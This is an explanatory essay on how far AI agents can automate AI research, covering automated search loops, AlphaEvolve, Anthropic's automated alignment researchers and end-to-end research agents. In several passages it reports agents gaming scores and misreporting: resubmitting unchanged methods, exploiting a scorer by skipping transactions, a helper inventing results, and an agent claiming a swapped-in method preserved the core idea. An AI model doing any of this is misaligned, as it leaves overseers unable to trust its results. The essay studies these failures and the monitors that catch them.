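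| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The exact numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs that used vastly more computing power. The total would also have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000, and many smaller improvements might partly explain that gap.

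Better training text could also account for some of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by pairing the model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. They attribute most of the progress to the data. Work on data is often breadth-first, since a better way of filtering web pages can usually be combined with improvements elsewhere.

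Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of the gains, but it warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. At the frontier, much of the improvement may come from larger scale rather than clever research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes more than 100% of the rise in top benchmark scores to scale.

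Small tweaks alone would not have produced the Transformer, which mattered more than all the tweaks together. But a large gain doesn't have to come at the end of a long chain of steps. The Transformer's central mechanism, attention, already existed in earlier translation systems, and its inventors' main step was building a network that relied on it almost entirely.

### Do long-tailed payoffs excuse failures?

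Defenders of automation guessed that a few experiments are valuable enough to make up for all the failures. The Transformer suggests they were right about the field as a whole. In the recent speedrun, the successes are more even in size, but most attempts still fail. The two contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One of them tried roughly 30 ideas over about three days, and the only one that worked made training 3.1% faster.

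The long tail supports the defenders' argument less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 experiments contain 100 points of possible progress. In one field, 100 of the experiments are worth one point each. In another, one experiment is worth 60 points and 40 are worth one point each. An agent that botches a fifth of its experiments at random, and never repeats them, loses 20 points on average in either field. In the first field, it almost always ends up with about 80 points. In the second, it usually gets about 92, but one time in five it botches the 60-point experiment and gets about 32.

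Failures are tolerable because each one wastes little time or compute and the agent can try again. If a run crashes, the agent can detect the failure and repeat the run. But if a bug makes a good idea look useless, the agent may never return to it, and in a field where a few ideas account for most of the progress, that idea could be the one that mattered most.

Agents do make this mistake. Prime Intellect found that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one run and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. In the May experiment, the agents gave up early on an optimizer called SOAP, but the recipe that later set Claude's record used a version of it. Stronger models retested borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 saved another 31 steps by retrying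 one such idea.

So a wrong rejection can be corrected if somebody later retests the idea, which is easier when a test takes minutes than when it takes a month.

### A real error that many people built on

The second-largest gain in the table came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's error falls as developers add parameters, training text and computing power. Developers wanted such formulas to decide whether to spend a given amount of computing power on a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. According to Kaplan's formulas, the best use of ten times the computing power was to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

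In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power. The difference from the old rule widens with scale. Under the old rule, a thousandfold increase in computing power would make the model about 170 times larger but the training text only 6 times larger. Under the new rule, both would grow about 32 times.

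Nothing had crashed, and within the range that Kaplan tested, the two rules lead to similar efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite two later studies that traced the error to several causes:

- Kaplan's models were too small to show the trend at larger sizes.
- He left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one, so leaving them out distorts the trend.
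- He kept the warmup, an initial period in which the model's learning rate gradually rises, the same length in every run.

Meanwhile, people built on the result. OpenAI cited Kaplan's analysis when it trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which was little text for such a large model. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on a similar amount. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with only 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

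Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 levels of computing power, a developer using the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing power to get the same performance. If cost rises in proportion, a model trained with $10 million of computing power would have cost $37 million under the old rule. They assume developers followed the two rules exactly, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

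This was a serious error in work that much later work depended on, but it didn't ruin that later work. GPT-3 was less efficient than it could have been, but it worked. In Kremer's terms, the mistake destroyed a share of the product's value, whereas under the formula pᴺ, every mistake would destroy all of it. Most other research of those years didn't depend on the exact balance between parameters and text. Once the correction came out, developers could apply it to their next model without redoing all their earlier work.

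Correcting the error still took two years, and Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to do it. Several companies had made their models too large for the amount of training text, so running more projects under the same assumption would not have exposed the problem. We know about this error because someone found it, whereas mistakes that ended a line of research, or that nobody has noticed yet, do not become famous examples.

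### What limits trial and error?

Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 named reliability as one obstacle to automating their work, along with open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports that they thought interpreting results required a lot of reliability, while debugging required less because it is easy to see whether a fix works. Some also expected computing power to limit AI agents, especially those that run their own experiments.

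Two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a written description. Agents already do this in the speedrun, and they choose many of the experiments too. The two speedrun contributors METR interviewed in 2026 did not see computing power as the obstacle. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

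That is probably true of a model that trains in under two minutes, but it isn't true of the largest models. METR points out that the effect of a new training method on a frontier model may not be visible until a company has spent millions of dollars. Nobody can try 10,000 variants at that price, so companies test ideas on small models first, and the results don't always hold for large ones.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They estimate that it is hundreds of times as efficient at 2023 budgets. Some ideas may even make small models worse and large models better, and a small-scale breadth-first search would discard them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that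 such ideas need testing at several scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until developers have the computing power to use them.

Time is a separate limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that experiments have serial depth, because some computations must wait for the results of others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Trammell argues that the speed of progress depends partly on how quickly people or AI systems find ways to divide up the work, and that researchers have barely studied this. He does not claim that serial depth will prevent rapid progress.

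Suppose each stage of the earlier ten-stage project takes a month of training. An agent that always succeeds finishes in ten months. The agent that succeeds half the time, with a perfect check after every stage, needs about 20 months on average if it makes one attempt at a time. If it makes four independent attempts at once, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, so the project takes just under 11 months but uses about 43 stage attempts instead of 20. Parallel attempts can therefore recover nearly all the time lost to failures, if somebody can pay for the chips and tell which attempt worked. The project would still take at least ten months, however many attempts ran in parallel.

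## What have agents achieved where each attempt can be scored automatically?

Agents do much better when a program can quickly and cheaply check whether each change has helped. Ryan Greenblatt gives examples in an early 2026 Redwood Research essay, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). In his trials, agents completed months' worth of human work on large software projects, but much less on a piece of AI research.

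Greenblatt thinks agents achieved the software results because they can write and run their own tests. An agent changes the program, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this until its budget runs out. It still gets confused and makes bad decisions, but these rarely ruin the project because the tests keep exposing the damage. The tests can be wrong too, so he suggests having several agents write them and improve them over time. In the three-state model of repair, good tests raise r, the chance of fixing a mistake on each step, and an agent that fixed every mistake could handle a project of any length.

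Greenblatt believes that agents do far worse when they cannot easily check their own work during a task, even if developers have a score they can use in training. He believes that performance drops less between these tasks and ones that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt's two software projects would each take people 3 to 30 years. He judges that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of that work. In one project, their program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The agents did not work entirely alone. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and during the runs he had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early.

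On the AI research task, the agents had to improve something that people had already optimised. He tentatively puts their progress at between a few days and just over a week of a strong professional's work. This task was also easy to check, so the lack of a check cannot explain the weaker result. The agents were bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time, and they mostly tried small adjustments. This single task suggests that research judgement still matters even when attempts can be scored.

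In March 2026, Greenblatt used these trials and other people's demonstrations to estimate the 50% horizon for easily checked software work that needs no new ideas. He put it between a month and several years, about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. For the end of 2026, he predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days than to months. He attributes the gap mostly to some tasks being harder for agents than others, and less to bad luck on any one task. If so, retrying would close only part of the gap.

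A project can take months of work without being a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose the goal is to copy an existing program that comes with thousands of tests. Someone new to the project can pick one failing test, fix that part and leave. A large team of such people might finish the project without anyone spending more than a few days on it. Sceptics can therefore accept the software results and still doubt that they carry over to research in which each finding determines the next question.

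### How a search loop works

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small open-source project, applies the same principle to training language models. The agent may edit only one file, a training script of about 630 lines. It repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or a network with fewer layers.
2. It runs the script, which trains a small language model for five minutes.
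3. Separate code, which the agent may not edit, scores how well the model predicts text it has not seen.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) instructs its agent to count a crash as a failed experiment unless the bug has an obvious fix. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same pattern works for any task that a script can score quickly.

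In Karpathy's own run, the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the code 11% faster, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Only one proposal in 35 helped, so the chance of 20 unchecked proposals all working would have been about 1 in 10³¹. When every proposal is scored, an agent can make steady progress with a success rate of 3% per proposal, far below the 99.9% that the sceptics ask for, because a rejected proposal takes only five minutes and leaves the code unchanged.

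The article also describes a smaller run that its writer left going overnight on a rented chip. The agent ran 40 experiments. It kept 9 changes and discarded 28, and the other 3 experiments crashed. The model's error on unseen text fell by 5.9%, and the memory it needed fell from 44 to 17 gigabytes. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, because this fitted more updates into the five-minute limit. That change might not help a longer training run, so the agent was partly optimising for the time limit.

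Experiments 30 to 38 then produced nothing worth keeping. The writer found in the logs that a linter, a program that automatically tidies code, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent compared saved versions of the file but never checked what actually ran. It kept proposing ideas and recording plausible numbers, and the writer estimates that this wasted about four hours of computing.

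This silent error did limited damage. The score still measured the code that ran, so the improvements the agent kept were real, even though its explanation of them might have been wrong. For the same reason, the unnoticed bug in the NanoGPT speedrun did not invalidate the records. The linter may not have caused the plateau, since the agent could have run out of easy improvements. Checking the file before each experiment would have caught the problem, and the writer says this takes three lines of code.

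Chance probably accounts for some of the kept changes in loops like this. If none of the 40 changes had any effect and the scores varied only at random, an agent that kept every change that beat the best score so far would still keep about three, or about six in a run of 700.

Newer agents may be better at noticing problems outside the code they are editing. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to improve a software-repair system by changing its training data, training code or scaffold. Astra found from records of failed attempts that the system was running the wrong copy of Python. Fixing this raised the number of validation tasks solved from 45 to 55 out of 150, with no further training.

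Astra also departed from the simple keep-or-discard rule. When it expanded the training data from 1,536 examples to 4,096, the system solved 54 tasks, one fewer than before. Astra kept the larger dataset anyway and trained on it a second time, and the system then solved 68. Under a strict rule, Astra would have discarded the larger dataset, although a second round of training on the smaller one might have worked just as well. The benchmark's wider results are less impressive, since agents mostly adjusted settings when they changed the training code.

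### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Autoresearch follows a single line of versions, while evolutionary systems keep many programs at once, so a program that isn't currently the best can still lead to a better one. An early example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searched for small programs to solve mathematical problems. Its best-known result was a large cap set, a collection of points in which no three lie on a line.

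Only 4 of 140 independent runs found that result, and the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) treats this as a weakness in reproducibility. That success rate is good enough for someone who only wants the cap set. If each run has a 4 in 140 chance, 80 runs give a 90% chance of finding it at least once, and a computer can check that no three points are in line.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the first large system of this type, which can change whole programs instead of single functions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides it into a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a group of language models that alter some of the better programs in the collection. The evaluator, which the user usually writes, runs and scores each new program. The generator then builds on the high-scoring programs in the next round. DeepMind used a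 fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer, better ones.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve developed the program that found this method through 15 changes, scoring the program after each one.

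AlphaEvolve has also done some AI research. It made one important calculation in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but that shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because training involves much other work.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly uses the system to help design its next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind chose these examples to show its system's greatest successes, and it does not report how often AlphaEvolve found nothing useful.

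Other developers have since built cheaper and more open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for fitting circles into a space, for $28 in total. It used a single script that prompts a language model for one change at a time and doesn't maintain a collection of programs. A large system seems unnecessary when the problem is narrow and the check is exact.

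The latest systems give the generator more freedom. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve normally produce each candidate with one request to a language model, which cannot run anything before submitting the candidate. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent can run its own experiments between official evaluations. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion energy. Formal verification relies on a proof checker, so very few wrong answers get through.

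It is not clear how many parallel attempts such a system should make. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods that used the same language model. On one task with a budget of about 800 proposals, one method did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and another with 36 runs of 22. The methods' ranking also depended on the number of runs, and one that came last with a single run came first with 40.

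### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tried a similar loop on alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner describe agents that retrained small language models to remove one kind of bad behaviour at a time. They chose ten:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a harmful request that someone has disguised (a jailbreak)
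- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- taking harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage (power seeking)
- lying under pressure (deception)
- making claims that a given source does not support (hallucination)
- letting a person's demographic group affect the answer (social bias)
- misusing personal information (privacy violation)
- exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal (reward hacking)
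- answering confidently without knowing (concealing uncertainty)

For each problem, a group of agents first surveyed the existing research. Then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent started each round with a fresh context and a file of notes, so that a long history could not fill its memory. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any of its results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and then the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

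The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so an agent could not win by improving only one. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, while one that closed 50% on the first and nothing on the second would score zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

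On all ten problems, the top method beat the original model even on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that researchers selected for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so scoring them on several seems to have mattered.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in language-model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

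Anthropic's team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, and nobody had a chance to fix one that narrowly failed. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so selection error inflates it. A fairer test would give people the same chips and 48 hours, or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts. The study does support a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents try many methods, and people then refine the best ones.

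The agents did not seem to need people to choose their direction, though. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own. In a smaller experiment, agents made less progress when they could not read one another's results. This suggests that parallel agents make more progress when they share results, but the experiment had only one run with sharing and one without.

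The team also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought Opus to 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The scores are close, but Sonnet was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's full training had to cover much more.

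By Anthropic's own figures, its models' speed-up on a task of making training code faster rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The possible speed-up also depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so these figures are better evidence of progress on this task than of how much faster AI research has become. AlphaEvolve's improvement had only a small effect on Gemini's total training time, which is another reason not to equate the two.

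### When the score is wrong

Extra attempts also give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. In experiments by Oved and colleagues, one task was to arrange 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The scoring program checked the transactions in the schedule but not whether any were missing. Two of the 40 runs of one method produced programs that scheduled a single transaction and skipped the other 99. The best of these scored about four times higher than any earlier result.

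A single run would probably have missed this flaw. Among 40 runs, the false result had the highest score. The researchers investigated because the record was so extreme. Another method's best program had left out about 45 transactions in one of its three test cases, but its score looked much less suspicious.

Long loops can also drift towards changes that raise the score more than they improve the model. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran loops modelled on autoresearch for 500 rounds on four language tasks. The agents kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the loop's own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. However, even a real improvement might have had a smaller effect on the separate tests, because they used other kinds of text and questions.

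He et al. reduced the problem by steering agents towards neglected kinds of change and rejecting repeated ideas. Every ten rounds they also ran a separate test, and restored an earlier version if the gap had grown too large. The share of the gain that carried over to tests outside the loop rose by about 84%. These remedies require someone to supply extra tests that the agent is not optimising for.

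Some agents deliberately game the score. In the Anthropic study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, and none produced a method that the team reported. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, made the final judgement on suspected cheating, so the monitors may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

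Cheating has made METR's horizons hard to interpret as well. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it as intended. Its estimate of the 50% horizon depends on what it does with those runs:

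| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures could make the model look too weak, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model doing the same work, so an automatically scored success rate means little until someone has checked how the agent achieved it.

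### How much AI research has a usable score?

Greenblatt thinks that most research at AI companies is not easy and cheap to check. The parts that he thinks do qualify are these:

- writing a fast version of an experiment or a type of network from an exact description, because the agent can compare it with a slower version that is known to work
- building internal tools with clear requirements
- running some cheap experiments, such as comparing prompts or scaffolds on a good benchmark
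- making some applications of AI more efficient

He is unsure about preparing data and building the environments in which companies train agents, because their quality is hard to judge. Most of the remaining research requires expensive experiments or depends on judgement about which idea to pursue and what the results mean. He therefore expects agents that excel only at easily checked work to speed up AI research moderately, until the rest becomes the bottleneck. An extreme advantage in easily checked work could still matter a great deal if it made small experiments far more productive.

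Where each attempt can be scored automatically, the defenders of automation are mostly right. The loops show that agents can build long sequences of improvements even when nearly all their proposals fail. But this depends as much on how quickly each experiment runs as on the automatic scoring. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take less than two and a half days of training time on one chip, but at a day each they would take almost two years. To make progress with only 20 experiments, an agent would have to choose ones that succeed much more often than one time in 35.

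The Anthropic team expects the same difficulty in alignment research. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, so testing a fix for them would take far longer than the study's 30-minute training runs. Other failures have no benchmark yet because nobody has seen them, or because they were too minor in weaker models. The team suggests training a model to predict a new system's likely failures so that people can build tests for them. Until such a test exists, someone has to judge the work without a score. Bowkis and colleagues worry that every reviewer would miss some mistakes, and more attempts will not reveal those.

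## What happens when agents carry out an open-ended research project alone?

Open-ended research has no automatic score, so an agent has to decide what to try, what would count as evidence and whether its answer is any good. Three groups have let agents attempt such research from start to finish and described the results in some detail. Their reports cover only nine projects in total, if the AI Scientist's projects are limited to the papers its makers sent out for review.

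### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several university researchers, takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. According to Sakana AI, the work first appeared as a preprint, followed by an improved second version and then an article in *Nature*. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, puts the cost of the 2024 version at $15 a paper.

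Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two ways of running it. In the simpler one, a person supplies working code for a basic training run, and the system modifies that code in up to five experiments, one after another. If an experiment crashes, the system gets up to four tries at repairing it. In the more ambitious one, the system writes its own code and works through four stages:

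1. It gets a basic version of the experiment to run.
2. It tunes the settings.
3. It carries out the main experiments.
4. It removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.

Within each stage, the system searches over experiments as a tree. It runs several variants in parallel, then creates new ones from some of them, to fix a bug or improve a variant that already works. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the most promising variant, and the next stage starts from there. One experiment may take up to an hour, and Lu and colleagues say a whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

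This search handles crashes well but has more trouble with silent errors. A variant counts as working if its code runs and a model finds nothing wrong with its plots. Another model comments on the code and may catch some mistakes. But if the chosen variant tests the wrong thing and nobody notices, every later stage builds on it. The system can repeat an experiment with different random numbers, which guards against chance results but not against a bug that all the repetitions share.

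The team tested the system by sending three of its papers to a workshop on deep-learning ideas that had failed, held at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would otherwise very probably have accepted it. The other two scored below the threshold. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

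The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Three ordinary papers, each with a 70% chance, would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time and at most one about 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore slightly worse than expected from typical submissions, but three papers are far too few to tell whether the difference is real.

People also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, and their checks included whether the code correctly implemented the idea. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the same three papers would still have existed, among many others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find them. Comparing the code with the paper's claims is also one of the best ways to catch a silent error, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the system would do without people.

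An unattended system would need an automatic reviewer, and Lu and colleagues built one. They tested it on conference papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. It accepted 83% of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those that the conference had rejected. If one in ten generated papers were good enough to accept, the reviewer would approve about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones out of every 100, so only 15% of the approved papers would be good. Generating more papers is cheap, at $15 each, but most of the additional approved papers would also be bad.

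Human reviewers do only slightly better. When another conference, NeurIPS, had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other accepted and 17% of those that the other rejected. At those rates, 24% of the approved papers in the example would be good. Conference decisions are also an imperfect measure of quality, so some of the "bad" papers that the automatic reviewer approved may have been fine.

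Lu and colleagues list common errors in the system's papers, including naive ideas, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. The most serious error for a long chain of work is an incorrect implementation of the main idea, because the paper's conclusions are then about a method that nobody tested.

### Four projects with a lighter scaffold

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far language models could get with basic tools and little surrounding software. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, wrote hypotheses, planned experiments, judged results, suggested revisions and outlined papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments using Claude models from 2025. The process began with more than 135 published papers and ended with four projects. Three failed, and one became a published paper.

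One of the failures is about as close to the sceptics' argument as a real case gets. The project concerned world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment so that an agent can plan. World models often learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The new idea was to have one reconstruct the way another AI model represents the image, in the hope that it would keep the details that matter. To test this, the coding agent needed a baseline, and the plan called for Dreamer, a well-known world model. The trouble then spread in roughly this way:

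1. The instructions mentioned modern practices, so the agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software library instead of using the original code.
2. The rewritten version had several faults. It produced images of the wrong size and did not work for the chosen control task.
3. The agent also gave it dummy rewards, all zero, in place of the real ones. The part of Dreamer that learns which situations are good had nothing to learn from, while the other parts went on training.
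4. Training became unstable, the plots showed zeros, and the evaluation scores meant nothing.
5. When the agent added the new idea, it included a command that cut off the learning signal. The world model could no longer learn from the one thing that the project was supposed to test.

The baseline ended up 95% below its established performance. An evaluating agent eventually noticed, judged the experiment invalid, and called for a complete rewrite.

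Fixing the baseline would not have saved the project, though, because the plan assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed collection of recordings. Dreamer has to act in its environment and collect new data as it improves, so even a flawless implementation of the plan would have produced a useless comparison. Comparing the baseline with published results before testing the new idea would also have been easy and would have shown at once that something was badly wrong, but the agents went ahead anyway.

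The idea itself may not have been very promising either. A researcher who worked on one of the papers behind it told Trehan and Chopra about having tried a similar approach early on, and said that it can lose fine detail. Researchers rarely publish failures like that, so a language model has little chance to learn about them.

In another project, the agent dropped the main contribution. The idea was to combine a planner that searches a tree of possible actions with a world model that can represent chance. The agent had written the planner to handle one situation at a time, but the training code fed it many at once, and the run completed less than 1% of its planned steps in an hour. The agent ran into time limits, replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, and reported that this preserved the core idea. Outside experts had warned that the method would need a lot of computation,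 but the plan did not address this.

Here too, the evaluating agent noticed the switch. It also pointed out that the test was too easy to show anything, because the new method and the baseline both avoided nearly every catastrophe in the simulated world. The agents had also run the test with only one random seed.

The project that failed earliest tried to teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding agent kept installing an unmaintained version of the game. Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative, but whenever something else broke, it attributed the error to the alternative and went back to the old version. In both runs, it also reduced the method to a rough skeleton to fit everything in one file.

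For the fourth project, Trehan and Chopra chose an idea because it looked easy to carry out. The method was meant to detect jailbreaks by asking a model the same thing several times and checking whether the answers differed in meaning, but it missed between 85% and 98% of them. An agent, rather than a person, then responded well to the failure by suggesting that the project become a study of why the method had failed. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in almost the same words every time, so their answers hardly vary.

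Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Three of the paper's four reviewers, including the only human one, rated it a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, analysis and writing, but the small share that people contributed may well have kept false claims out of the paper. People had to notice that some of the output was degenerate and that some results were not statistically significant. They also edited the paper in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims, because the agents tended to greatly exaggerate the importance of their work.

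Coding was still a serious obstacle for agents of that generation. In *EXP-Bench*, a set of tasks from published AI papers, agents scored 20% to 35% on individual parts of an experiment, such as its design, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments in full.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Agents based on newer models can do the coding. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, who also looked for a better way to judge the results. Peer review is unreliable, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that was accepted. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

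They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, credits the idea to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters directly. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops, without knowing the right answers or reacting to harmless changes. The detector also had to use a distinctive property of these models.

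Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a high level of reasoning, in a scaffold called OpenClaw that works with models from different developers. Each had $3,000 to spend on using the model, separate credits for renting chips, its own computer and full internet access. Each could delegate work to helper agents, ask one of them to review its draft, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

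Kirgis and colleagues first gave the two agents five days, then added a sixth when both handed in papers that the agents' own reviewers rated a weak reject. The researchers also intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were very hard to follow.

Apart from that bug, the agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed faults in their computing environment, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. Nine of the eleven who answered thought one would, but neither agent did.

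The agents even caught some silent errors. In the detector project, a second experiment seemed to overturn the main result, and the agent checked its statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five. Both the agent and the researchers may have missed other cases, but this is a better record than the studies of repair in older agents would suggest. The researchers also found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more attractive claim, although most of the collaborators had expected selective reporting.

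Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa gave the persona paper a 2 and Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper a 1. The collaborators' median estimate for the chance of at least a weak accept had been 30%, so the result was not a great surprise.

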